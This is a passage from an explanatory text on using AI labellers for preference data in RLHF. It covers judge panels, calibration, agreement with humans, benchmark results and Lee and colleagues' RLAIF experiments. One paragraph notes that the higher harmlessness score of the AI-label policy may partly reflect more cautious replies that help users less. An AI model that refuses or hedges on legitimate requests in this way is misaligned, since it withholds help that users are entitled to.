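The calibrated label is the most sensible here, but the formula assumes that the labellers' errors are independent. If the two weaker labellers always gave the same verdict, they should count as one, and A's label would rise to 0.86. In practice, developers use human-labelled pairs to correct the combined probability, for example with temperature scaling.

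None of these rules can remove an error that all the labellers share. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three leading models scored other models' diagnoses, and the researchers averaged the scores. The averages were consistently stricter than the scores from panels of medical experts, so the researchers calibrated them on 300 expert scores. Taking the median would not have helped, because the three models' scores agreed closely.

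Kohli tested whether weighting the votes differently could improve the nine-judge panel's results. Weighting each vote by the judge's accuracy raised the MNLI result from 72.0% to 72.2% and left RewardBench at 92.7%. The judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged only from 64% to 72%, so their weights were nearly equal. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from how the judges agree, without reference answers, lowered the MNLI result to 70.7%. When judges share mistakes, their agreement can cause such a method to overestimate their accuracy.

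*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion about soft labels. The study compared full panels of 38 to 174 judges and reward models with the five most accurate members of each panel. It used half of the labelled pairs to fit the weights and the final correction. The table gives the average log loss on the other half (lower is better).

| Benchmark | Five most accurate | Full panel |
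|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| RewardBench | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| LLMBar | 0.014 | 0.012 |

Weak judges can improve probabilities because their disagreement with other judges helps identify difficult pairs. Even a judge that is right only 30% of the time is informative, because the formula gives it a negative weight, which reverses its vote. Without calibration, however, dropping weak judges sometimes improved accuracy. A developer who only needs hard labels, or has no human labels for fitting, has less reason to keep weak judges.

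These losses are low enough to call for some caution. Picking the wrong winner gives a loss of at least 0.69 on that pair, so an average loss of 0.006 on RewardBench means that the full panel was wrong on fewer than 1% of pairs. Kohli's nine judges were wrong on 7.3% of a sample from the same benchmark, and the best of them on 4.5%. Li's panel was much larger and consisted mostly of reward models, but the difference is big enough that developers should check the method on their own pairs. Results on benchmarks with a known winner are also weak evidence of how well the method works on pairs where people's tastes differ.

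A panel is not always worth the extra computation when human ratings are available for training. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, trained small reward models on human ratings of writing feedback. The models' scores correlated at 0.43 with new human ratings of overall quality, compared with 0.38 for an ensemble of language-model judges. For their final evaluation, they used three judges and counted a judge's vote only if it gave the same verdict in both orders. This filter removes verdicts that change with the order, which a plain majority vote would include.

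### When to keep the disagreement

Whether to keep a split vote in the label depends on what caused the split. If the question has a correct answer, a split is a useful sign of doubt. On MNLI, Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of the items where it was unanimous and on 63.1% of the rest. Soft labels can preserve that difference.

If the split comes from different criteria, as with Bai and colleagues' principles, the choice depends on what one values. The share of votes is then a reasonable label if the developer has chosen the mix of criteria deliberately. If the split comes from position bias, it contains nothing worth learning, so developers should average each labeller's verdicts over both response orders before combining them across labellers.

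Disagreement among models is a poor substitute for disagreement among people. Li and colleagues compared the votes of 32 models with the distribution of human labels on the three inference tasks. They calculated how many randomly chosen people would estimate the human split as accurately as the models did. Suppose people divide 70 to 30 between two answers and all 32 models choose the more popular one. The panel's squared error is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. The expected squared error from asking one random person is 1 − 0.7² − 0.3² = 0.42, and asking n people divides this error by n. The panel is therefore as accurate as 0.42 / 0.18 = 2.3 people on this item.

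Across the full datasets, the 32 models were equivalent to 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar models raised these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. So if a label is meant to show how people's opinions divide, asking five people about a pair would typically give a better estimate than asking any number of such models.

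## Subjective and well-defined tasks: where AI labels can stand in for human ones

Measuring how people's opinions divide is only worthwhile if the label should record opinion. Suppose a user asks for 17 × 24, and one reply gives 408 while the other gives 418. A calculator can show that the first reply is correct, so its label should be 1 no matter how many people prefer the second. If both replies give 408, the label should be 0.5 unless the developer also cares about something else, such as clear working.

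A comparison of two summaries of the kitten post on accuracy alone can also have a correct label, but somebody has to read the post to find it. In one summary, the agency disclaimed responsibility for vet bills, while in the other, it refused to pay them. The writer mentions a disclaimer but no refusal, so the first summary is more accurate. Nearly all careful readers would agree on this pair, but they might disagree if one summary had a wrong date and the other left out an important fact.

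When the task is subjective, such as choosing between a rhyming and an unrhymed poem about autumn, the correct soft label is the share of people who prefer the rhyming poem. The developer must first decide which people count, since schoolchildren and poetry editors may have different preferences.

Many preference pairs involve both fact and taste. In an example that Liu and colleagues reproduce, a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, while another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests that the user check because political positions can change. Factual accuracy decides this label, but if both models had named Ramaphosa, the choice would have depended on whether the user likes such reminders.

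In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) propose that a labeller first check whether a response follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and only then its style. For a question about the capital of Spain, the wrong answer "Barcelona" therefore ranks above "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't attempt an answer. This order suits exam questions, but someone who asks for a comforting message may care more about its tone than about a small factual error.

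### The argument from human agreement

The main argument for using AI labels on tasks like summarization is that an AI labeller agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another. Replacing a human annotator with the AI should then change the labels no more than replacing that annotator with another person. On summaries, PaLM 2 Large matched 78% of human labels, while human annotators agreed with each other 73 to 77% of the time.

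Under two assumptions, these figures favour the labeller. Suppose every pair has a true answer, and each annotator finds it with probability a, independently of the others. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong. Taking 75% as their agreement rate,

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.75, which gives a ≈ 0.85

If the labeller is right with probability b, its agreement with an annotator is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) = 0.78, which gives b ≈ 0.90

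The labeller would be right more often than the annotators. In this model, a labeller can also agree with an annotator more often than two annotators agree with each other, because a perfect labeller would match a single annotator 85% of the time.

The result changes a lot under other assumptions that fit the same 78%:

| Assumption | Annotator is right | Labeller is right |
|---|---|---|
| All errors are independent | 85% | 90% |
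| On 10% of pairs, people and the labeller all make the same mistake | 75% | 80% |
| On 5% of pairs, people all make the same mistake and the labeller avoids it | 80% | 97% |
| People agree on 85% of the pairs used to test the labeller | 92% | 83% |

The last row matters most for this study. Lee and colleagues measured the labeller's 78% only on pairs with confident human labels, and they don't report how often a second annotator would agree on those pairs. If that rate is above 78%, the labeller is less accurate than the annotators, even though 78% is higher than the annotators' 73 to 77% agreement on the whole dataset.

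Annotators and the AI labeller are also likely to share some errors. If both favour a longer summary that contains a mistake, their shared error raises agreement. If the annotators share an error that the labeller avoids, agreement falls. The agreement rates alone can't show which case is more common.

When the choice is a matter of taste, the same arithmetic means something different. If people split 85 to 15 on every pair, two randomly chosen people still agree about 75% of the time. But 85% is now the size of the majority, 90% is how often the labeller sides with it, and the minority isn't wrong.

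The ceiling also depends on how disagreement is spread across pairs. Suppose people are unanimous on half of the pairs and evenly divided on the other half. They again agree with each other 75% of the time, but no labeller can match a single annotator more than 75% of the time, because any choice on a divided pair matches only half of the people. So when human agreement is 75%, the ceiling can be anywhere between 75% and 85%, and locating it requires several human labels per pair.

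An AI labeller may be as accurate as a typical human annotator, but it usually replaces a whole group of them, so its quirks affect every label instead of partly cancelling out, as different annotators' quirks do.

### Mathematics, code and facts

The case for AI labels is strongest for questions with right and wrong answers, and recent models have improved a great deal on these. To build JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept those it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. This produced 350 pairs of answers: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so their style does little to show which is correct. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong.

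GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt. A judge guessing at random in each order would be right both times on only 25% of pairs, so Tan and colleagues are a little harsh in describing that score as no better than random guessing. GPT-4o reached 56.6% when the prompt asked for a reference answer first. OpenAI's o3-mini, an early reasoning model, later reached 80.9% at its highest setting. It got every coding pair right but only 67.5% of the knowledge pairs, probably because longer reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned.

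*Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares judges on JudgeBench and on MT-Bench, which uses human preference as the reference. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If each response wins half the time, 75% agreement gives a kappa of 0.5.

| Judge | MT-Bench (human preference) | JudgeBench (correct answer) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.31 |
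| GPT-4.1 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 |

The best AI judges of 2026 are much better than GPT-4o at identifying correct answers. However, their JudgeBench scores may overstate how well they would label a current policy's responses, because GPT-4o wrote the benchmark's answers and a much stronger model can probably spot its mistakes easily.

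When Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, that model's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% on the first set to 44.8% on the second. Other models were also less accurate on the new pairs. A labeller no stronger than the policy may therefore do badly on the questions where the policy most needs correction.

Recognising a right answer was not reliably easier than producing one. When the researchers had four models answer the questions directly, each model's overall accuracy was close to its accuracy as a judge. GPT-4o judged 75.0% of the mathematics pairs correctly and solved 58.9% of the problems, but on coding it judged 59.5% correctly and solved 73.8%. All four models were better at writing code than at judging it. For code, running tests on both responses where possible is better than asking a labeller which one works.

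RewardBench 2 covers more kinds of task. The judge must pick the one right response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The exception is questions with several right answers, which have their own scoring rule. The next table gives results that Malik and colleagues published in mid-2025 for two general models and a small conventional reward model.

| Domain | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) |
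|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 89.8% | 74.9% | 77.6% |
| Factuality | 75.5% | 82.7% | 84.6% |
| Precise instructions | 61.9% | 41.9% | 66.3% |
| Safety | 88.1% | 89.5% | 96.7% |
| Focus on the request | 80.5% | 86.2% | 98.4% |
| Several right answers | 81.1% | 83.7% | 81.2% |

The lowest scores are for precise instructions, the domain with the least room for opinion. These include requests such as answering without the letter u, which a one-line program can check perfectly. Language models find such rules hard to verify because they read text in tokens instead of letters. A well-defined task can therefore still be a poor fit for an AI labeller.

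The factuality scores warrant some caution. Malik and colleagues classified most of those responses by asking two language models whether each was accurate and keeping the cases where both agreed. They spot-checked the results, but the reference labels could still contain errors common to many models, and a judge that made the same errors would be marked correct.

Newer models do much better overall. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven recent open models, including Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored between 89% and 95% on RewardBench 2, compared with 79.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. Part of the gain could come from differences in how the two studies may have set up the test.

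A model with high average accuracy can still do badly on one kind of question. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) had recent models classify answers as accurate or not. GPT-5.5 was right on 97.1% of about 1,800 answers, but 52 of its 53 errors fell in one subset of about 140, where it was right only 63% of the time. On that subset, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored about 34% and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 83%. Before relying on a labeller for factual tasks, developers should check its accuracy on each kind of question in their dataset.

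### Where several answers are defensible

On MT-Bench, kappa rises only from 0.45 for GPT-4o to 0.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the JudgeBench figures nearly triple. The judge that Whitehouse and colleagues trained to reason also improved on questions with checkable answers but hardly at all at matching human votes.

One explanation is that the judges are already near the limit that human disagreement places on how well they can match human labels. This can't fully explain GPT-4o's results, because Wang and colleagues found it wrong on about 13% of MT-Bench pairs where the human verdicts were unanimous. It may explain most of the remaining gap for the best models of 2026, which are closer to the limit. Settling the question would require the same judges' results on the unanimous pairs alone.

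*JudgeProfile* reports a similar gap on newer data. Its seven models scored between 59% and 66% on Arena-Expert, a set of human votes on demanding prompts, in both settings the study compares. The same models scored between 67% and 94% on JudgeBench, where answers are checkable. Kimi-K3 had the highest JudgeBench score in one setting and the lowest Arena-Expert score, so results on checkable tasks are a poor guide to choosing a model to label preferences.

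People also disagree when judging finished policies. In Lee and colleagues' human evaluations, agreement between the three raters, measured by Kendall's W, was between 0.6 and 0.7, where 1 means identical rankings. For three raters, these values correspond to an average correlation of only 0.4 to 0.55 between two people's rankings.

Some questions have several equally correct answers. Malik and colleagues wrote 102 of these, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". To do well, a reward model has to score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers has to exceed the spread among the correct ones. Otherwise, reinforcement learning would push the policy towards the highest-scoring colour more strongly than away from wrong answers.

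For a pair of replies that say "red" and "green", the correct label is 0.5. Human hard labels would average about 0.5 if different people picked different colours. An AI labeller with a slight but constant preference for red would pick red every time, and training on its hard labels would teach the policy to stop saying green. Soft labels avoid this only if the labeller's probabilities are close to 0.5. Developers can also let the labeller answer "tie" and leave those pairs out.

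### Whose preferences the labels reproduce

When annotators disagree, the simplest statistical model treats the disagreement as carelessness. It multiplies the gap between the two responses' scores by a number β that stands for the annotator's reliability:

P(annotator prefers A) = sigmoid(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores one point higher, an annotator with β = 2 chooses it 88% of the time and one with β = 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time. All annotators with a positive β favour the same response and differ only in how consistently they choose it. This assumption is reasonable for the sum and the accuracy of a summary, but it doesn't hold for two readers with opposite tastes in poetry.

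Liu and colleagues describe models whose scores depend on information about the person, such as background or country. They argue that statisticians must decide whether to estimate the average preference, a subgroup's preference, each user's own preference, or a compromise between groups before they decide how to estimate it.

This choice matters even when the labels are accurate. Suppose 60% of users prefer short replies and 40% prefer long ones. A soft label of 0.6 for the short reply is correct for the population as a whole. A reward model trained on these labels scores short replies slightly higher, and a policy that maximises this score writes short replies for everybody. To serve the other 40%, the developer needs to make the labels depend on the user, for example by describing the user in both the labelling prompt and the policy's prompt.

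An AI labeller's preferences come from several groups of people, including those who wrote its training text, the annotators whose choices shaped it during preference training, and the developer who writes the preamble. Bai and colleagues told their labeller to choose what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say, but left the model to infer what such a person would be like. Lee and colleagues warn that a labeller's biases can pass into its labels, and that training may then amplify those biases.

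An overall agreement rate can hide large differences between groups. If a labeller matches 80% of the labels from a group that makes up three quarters of the annotators, and 60% of the labels from everyone else, its overall agreement is 75%. Most preference datasets include no information about their annotators, so developers can't calculate agreement by group. They can with the PRISM dataset, which is the source of the question about the South African president. It contains feedback on 21 language models from 1,500 people in 75 countries, along with information about each participant.

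Human labels may not represent a policy's users better than AI labels do, because annotators hired for one project may resemble each other more than they resemble those users. A developer can describe a different group to an AI labeller in minutes, whereas recruiting that group takes far longer. But the developer still needs labels from members of the group to check whether the AI labels as they would.

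### Noisy people and biased models

Nathan Lambert's online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) offers the rule of thumb that human preference data is high-noise and low-bias, while AI preference data is low-noise and high-bias. Human data is harder to collect and filter but gives a reliable signal once cleaned. AI data is easier to start with, but its systematic errors can have unexpected effects on a model trained on it.

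More data reduces noise but not bias. Suppose people are evenly divided between formal and informal replies, and the AI labeller prefers formal ones on 58% of pairs. Its estimate stays about 8 percentage points off however many labels it produces. With n human labels, the standard error of the estimated share is 0.5 / √n, which is also 8 points at about 40 labels. So 40 human labels estimate this division about as accurately as a million AI labels. But a reward model has to learn thousands of such preferences, and collecting 40 human labels for each would be expensive.

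In the AlpacaFarm experiment, human labels varied much more than those from a single GPT-4 prompt. Evidence that AI labels are more biased than human ones is harder to interpret. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested six frontier models as judges on RewardBench and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences. Their average accuracy was 89% on RewardBench, with a correlation of 0.44 between their errors, and 68% on the safety pairs, with a correlation of 0.41.

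Judges that repeatedly disagree with the human labels on the same pairs may well share a bias. But errors in the human labels would produce the same pattern, since every judge that picks the better response is marked wrong when the human label is wrong. Suppose two judges are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, and 25% of the human labels are wrong. Both judges would then appear to be 70% accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.57. The safety result could therefore come from biased judges, careless annotators or both. Collecting several new human labels for the disputed pairs would help separate these explanations.

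The rule has clear exceptions. Human labellers share biases too, such as the preference for longer responses in AlpacaFarm and for evasive refusals among Anthropic's early crowdworkers. A test that treats human labels as the truth can't detect these biases. Tan and colleagues warn that on difficult questions, crowdworkers may choose the answer that is longer or sounds more plausible. AI labels can be quite noisy when the labelling model is small, the criterion is vague or the model samples its reasoning at random.

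Lambert adds that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies find that AI data performs comparably. Their view is weak evidence about label quality, because they publish little about what they use the data for. Lambert mentions that they may value human data for finer control over a product's behaviour, but says nobody has studied this.

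### Combining human and AI labels

If people and models make different kinds of mistakes, using both should help, most simply by pooling their labels. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model for summaries on both OpenAI's human labels and labels from PaLM 2 Large. Human evaluators preferred the policy trained with this reward model to the starting policy on 71% of summaries, compared with 74% for the policy trained using human labels alone. The difference was not statistically significant, and in a direct comparison people had no clear preference between the two.

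The paper's description suggests that the AI labels covered pairs that people had already labelled. If so, pooling human and AI labels had little chance of helping. The second label adds little when the two agree. If a person chose A and the AI labeller gives A a probability of 0.1, training on both is like training on a soft label of 0.55, regardless of which was right. Human labels were also plentiful in this experiment, so the AI labels weren't needed to make up a shortage.

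Lee and colleagues suggest two alternatives they did not try. One is to collect far more AI labels than human ones. The other is to train on AI labels first and then collect human preferences between the improved policy's responses, so that people judge the kind of text the policy now produces.

A small human sample can also correct a large AI-labelled dataset. Suppose an AI labeller prefers the longer response on 68% of 100,000 pairs. People label 1,000 of these pairs and prefer the longer response on 60%, while the labeller's rate on the same 1,000 is 68%. Subtracting the 8-point difference from the labeller's overall rate gives an estimate of 60% for the full dataset. The same idea works for training a reward model:

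corrected loss = AI-label loss on all pairs + (human-label loss − AI-label loss) on the human sample

The term in brackets estimates how far the AI labels shift the loss from its value under human labels. Liu and colleagues mention a recent proof by Xia and co-authors that, under certain conditions, such combinations can recover human preferences from many biased AI labels and a few good human ones.

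The AI labels add more information when they match the human ones more often. In the length example, if the labeller and the annotators disagree on 22% of pairs, the correction makes 1,000 human labels about as informative as 1,120 would be without AI labels. If they disagree on 10%, the same 1,000 are about as informative as 2,560. (Giving the AI labels a smaller weight improves the result somewhat in both cases.) So a weak labeller saves few human labels if the developer wants an unbiased answer. The correction also removes only the average error. If the labeller favours length in chat but not in code, the developer needs a human sample from each.

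Routing sends each pair to either a person or the AI labeller, to use people where they help most. According to Lambert, later studies found that the best mix on a broad set of evaluations sends a set of challenging pairs to people and most of the others to a model. He puts the cost of a label in 2026 at $1 or more from a person and under $0.01 from an AI.

Suppose an AI labeller is right on 95% of 700 easy pairs and 60% of 300 hard pairs, while people are right on 90% of the easy pairs and 80% of the hard ones. If a human label costs $1 and an AI label costs $0.01, the options compare as follows.

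| Who labels the 1,000 pairs | Correct labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI labeller only | 84.5% | $10 |
| People only | 87.0% | $1,000 |
| People label 300 random pairs | 85.3% | $307 |
| People label the 300 hard pairs | 90.5% | $307 |

With perfect routing, the labels are better than those from people or AI alone, and they cost less than a third as much as using people throughout. Nearly all of this gain depends on finding the hard pairs. Developers can look for pairs where the labeller reports low confidence, but this misses those it gets confidently wrong, as Mukherjee and Sitaram's judges often did with deceptive pairs. They can also use the topic of the prompt, disagreement between labellers, or a small model trained on pairs with both human and AI labels to predict where the two differ.

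A pair can also be hard because people disagree about it, and one human label won't fix that. If people divide evenly between two poems, the AI labeller is right to give a probability of 0.5, and paying one person for a hard label replaces that accurate estimate with an arbitrary 0 or 1. A router should therefore look for pairs where people have relevant information that the labeller lacks. Training it to find them requires several human labels per pair.

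### Expert domains

Sometimes neither the crowdworker nor the AI labeller knows the correct answer to a question. If two replies about a drug interaction look equally competent to both, each may choose the more fluent one. Their high agreement would then reflect a shared preference for fluency, as in the table's row where people and the labeller share a mistake. Lee and colleagues write that experts trained to assign preferences under strict policies should be the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

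Agreement among several strong models can't replace that check. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four frontier models scored 23 models' answers to magistrate-level legal tasks. Any two judges put about 95% or more of all pairs of models in the same order. But those rankings average over many answers and include both very strong and very weak models, so it is much easier for judges to agree on them than on which of two good answers to the same question is better. The judges could also make the same mistakes about the law.

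*PLawBench* (2026), another legal benchmark, did compare AI judges with human experts. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, both also used as judges in Magis-Bench, scored answers on three kinds of task. On two of them, the models' scores correlated with the experts' about equally well, at about 0.81 on one task and 0.71 on the other. On the third, the correlation was 0.86 for Gemini 3 Pro but only 0.47 for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1's results on the first two tasks would not have predicted this, so AI labellers need to be checked against experts on every kind of task they will label.

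Experts can contribute more by writing reference answers than by labelling pairs, because one reference answer can be used to judge any number of responses to the same question. Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics drew on reference answers. Liu and colleagues cite a medical project in which GPT-4o supplied rewards by marking answers as correct or incorrect.

A reference answer is less useful when experts would give different advice. Two doctors may reasonably disagree about whether to operate, and a labeller with one doctor's answer in its prompt will mark the other's as wrong. The developer can instead ask several experts and either accept any answer that one of them would defend or record how their opinions split. When experts can't settle a question, such as whether a new proof is valid, the developer needs a different kind of check, like a formal proof verifier or an experiment.

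## Whether better labels produce a better model

Careful prompts, written rationales and panels of labellers mostly raise labeller agreement by a point or two. These gains are worthwhile only if they lead to a better policy after reward modelling and reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues tested this for summaries by training two policies that differed only in the prompt used to produce their labels.

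### Two prompts, two policies

The first policy was trained on labels that PaLM 2 Large gave with the Base prompt. These labels matched human preferences on 76.1% of pairs. The second policy was trained on labels given with the Detailed preamble and a written rationale, and these matched on 78.0%. Human evaluators preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time, significantly more than half. Adjusting for summary length reduces this preference rate to 55%.

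The evaluators also compared each policy with the starting policy, and the first won 63% of the time and the second 67%. The Bradley-Terry formula turns these rates into a second estimate of how the two policies compare:

ln(0.67 / 0.33) − ln(0.63 / 0.37) = 0.71 − 0.53 = 0.18, and sigmoid(0.18) = 0.54

The length-adjusted rates, 59% and 63%, also give 54%. The advantage of the better prompt was therefore probably nearer to 55% than to 59%.

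That is still a good improvement for a 1.9-point gain in agreement, but the experiment can't show that the higher agreement caused it. The two prompts may also have produced labels with different kinds of mistakes and levels of confidence. Lee and colleagues trained each policy only once, so their significance test covers chance in the evaluators' choices but not chance differences between training runs. They acknowledge that two policies are too few for a firm conclusion.

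### How a less accurate reward model can train the better policy

The reward models ranked in the opposite order. The one trained on the Base labels agreed with held-out human labels 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the one used to train the better policy. Lee and colleagues did not test why, but there are several ways the two results can both be true.

The two measurements used different pairs. The researchers measured labeller agreement only on pairs with confident human labels, but they describe no such filter for the held-out set. The Base prompt could do slightly worse on clear pairs and better on close ones, which would lower its agreement and raise the accuracy of its reward model.

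The labels may also have differed in confidence. Written rationales push labels towards 0 or 1, which widens the gap the reward model is trained to produce between the two responses' rewards. The target gap is 1.10 for a label of 0.75 and 3.89 for a label of 0.98, about three and a half times as large. The size of the gap affects reinforcement learning, even though it doesn't affect accuracy. Lee and colleagues' policies maximised reward minus a fixed penalty for moving away from the starting model, so multiplying every reward by 3.5 is equivalent to dividing the penalty by 3.5. The second policy may simply have had more freedom to change. Rounding both sets of labels to 0 or 1 before training would test this.

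Razin and colleagues, who linked a narrow spread of scores to slow training, also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve the policy more slowly than one that ranks nearly every pair wrongly. In their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on an imperfect reward model with a wider spread sometimes worked better than training on the true reward. They first put the rewards on a common scale, so larger reward values alone can't explain those results.

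The held-out summaries came from older models, so a reward model's accuracy on them may be a poor predictor of its accuracy on the new policy's summaries.

Other experiments also found only a loose link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) measured both in a synthetic setting and found a weak positive correlation. Reward models with similar accuracy often led to policies of quite different quality. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones on three tasks (relevance, factuality and completeness). This is not a reason to make labels worse on purpose, because reward models that differ in accuracy usually differ in other ways too, including the spread of their scores.

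### AI labels against human labels

Lee and colleagues' main comparison involves a much larger change in the labels, replacing human labels with AI ones. For summaries and helpful dialogue, the second column of the table gives win rates over the starting policy, and for harmless dialogue it gives the share of replies that evaluators rated harmless. Each cell gives the AI-label result first.

| Task | AI v human labels | Adjusted for length | Reward-model accuracy |
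|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 71% v 73% | 59% v 61% | 74.2% v 79.3% |
| Helpful dialogue | 63% v 64% | 61% v 61% | 67.8% v 76.0% |
| Harmless dialogue | 88% v 76% | 91% v 78% | 69.7% v 72.1% |

Reward models trained on AI labels were less accurate than those trained on human labels on every task. But the resulting policies differed significantly only on harmlessness, where the AI-label policy did better. In direct comparisons with the human-label policy, the AI-label policy won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue.

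The most likely reason is that the accuracy test favours human labels, because its test labels come from the same source, while the win rates come from a separate evaluation. Helpful dialogue has the largest accuracy gap, 8.2 points, but almost no difference between the policies.

The harmlessness result is the most favourable to AI labels, but the harmless rate does not measure whether replies are useful. A policy that refused every request would score 100%. Some of the rise from the starting policy's 64% to 88% could come from more cautious replies that helped users less.

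To adjust for length, Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts an evaluator's choice from the ratio of the two responses' lengths, then used its prediction for responses of equal length. The method assumes that the regression captures the effect of length correctly. It may also remove some real improvement, because a longer summary can win by including a fact that the shorter one omits. The adjustment hardly affects the comparison between human and AI labels, because both policies wrote summaries of about the same length (164 characters on average with AI labels and 161 with human ones).

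On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither human nor AI labels produced a meaningful improvement after the length adjustment. The parity between human and AI labels therefore holds for tasks where preference training worked.

In the summaries the researchers read, the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as the age of a post's author, while the policy trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences. However, a blind comparison of 70 examples found no significant difference between the two policies in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

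Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) are less optimistic in *RLTHF*, where they argue that AI labels approximate human ones only to some extent. They report that their experiments on Anthropic's dialogue data and Reddit summaries support this.

One method corrects only the AI labels most likely to be wrong. It trains a reward model on the AI labels, then sorts the pairs by how strongly the model's scores agree with each label. Labels with strong agreement are mostly correct, because they fit a pattern that runs through the dataset. Labels with the strongest disagreement are mostly wrong, so the method reverses them without human review. People label pairs from the uncertain region next to these, and the cycle repeats with a new reward model. With 6 to 7% of the usual human labelling, the labels became about as accurate as a fully human set, and policies trained on them did better than policies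 trained on all the human labels. Because the two sets were about equally accurate, the advantage probably came from which pairs the method kept.

The sorting step is poor at catching mistakes that the labeller makes consistently, because they form a pattern across the dataset that the reward model will learn and support. The researchers have people check a small sample of the best-supported labels, which should catch a gross mismatch with human judgement but could easily miss a mild preference for longer responses.

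### What the labels cost

In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated the cost of one AI label from an average prompt of 830 tokens and a rationale of 61 tokens, which the labeller reads and writes once for each order of the summaries:

2 × (830 × $0.03 / 1,000 + 61 × $0.06 / 1,000) = $0.057, or about $0.06

The AI cost estimate uses GPT-4's prices, although PaLM 2 supplied the labels. The estimate for a human label is $0.67, based on Google Cloud's rate for simple text classification (about $0.11 per 50 words) and an average of 304 words for a post with its two summaries. Labelling all 92,000 summary pairs would have cost about $5,300 with the AI and $62,000 with people.

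The human cost is based on a flat rate per word read, however hard the judgment is. An expert would cost far more. The estimate leaves out setup costs, which are minor for a dataset this large but could exceed the savings for a few hundred pairs.

### A labeller no larger than the policy

The labeller, PaLM 2 Large, was much bigger than the policy, PaLM 2 XS. To find out whether the labeller has to be stronger than the policy, Lee and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with labels from PaLM 2 XS. The table compares this run with the others on summaries, and gives both results where the team evaluated the same kind of policy twice.

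| Source of labels | Labeller agreement | Reward-model accuracy | Win rate over starting policy | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 L, Base prompt | 76.1% | 77.9% | 63% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 L, Detailed prompt with rationale | 78.0% | 74.2% | 71%, 67% | 59%, 63% |
| People | – | 79.3% | 73%, 74% | 61%, 67% |

After the length adjustment, the small labeller's policy did as well against the starting policy as the large labeller's did in the main comparison, even though the two labellers' agreement differed by 15 points. This makes it doubtful that a 1.9-point difference in agreement produced a visible improvement.

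Variation between evaluations may explain this result. The adjusted win rate for human labels was 61% in one evaluation and 67% in another, so win rates from separate evaluations can differ by several points for reasons unrelated to the labels. A direct comparison of the policies trained on PaLM 2 XS and PaLM 2 L labels would have been more sensitive and might well have favoured the large labeller.

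The small labeller did succeed, even though it chose by position on more than half of the pairs. Averaging over both orders turns most of those verdicts into labels near 0.5, which have little influence on the reward model. The reward model can learn from the remaining labels as long as they favour the better summary on average. It was right 66.4% of the time, compared with 62.7% for the labels it learned from, although the researchers measured the two figures on different pairs. If the comparison is fair, many of the labeller's errors were noise that the reward model averaged out.

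Lee and colleagues got better results with direct RLAIF, which uses the labeller's scores from 1 to 10 as the reward instead of a reward model. With PaLM 2 XS as the labeller, evaluators preferred the direct RLAIF summaries to the starting policy's 74% of the time (65% after the length adjustment). They also preferred them 60% of the time (56% adjusted) to summaries from the policy trained with a reward model on the same labeller's verdicts.

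The researchers offer two reasons. Some of the labeller's judgment is lost when a reward model is trained to imitate it. The reward model also becomes less reliable as the policy changes, because it learned from the starting policy's responses, whereas the labeller isn't limited to those. However, without a reward model, the labeller must evaluate every response the policy writes during training, instead of labelling one dataset once, so Lee and colleagues used the small labeller here to save compute. A developer also has no stored labels to check or correct before training starts.

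On helpful dialogue, the policy trained with direct RLAIF won 66% of comparisons with the starting policy. The same model served as labeller and starting policy, so no outside knowledge entered the training. The model could evidently identify some good replies that it did not usually write, and training made it write them more often.

### Copying the labeller's answers instead

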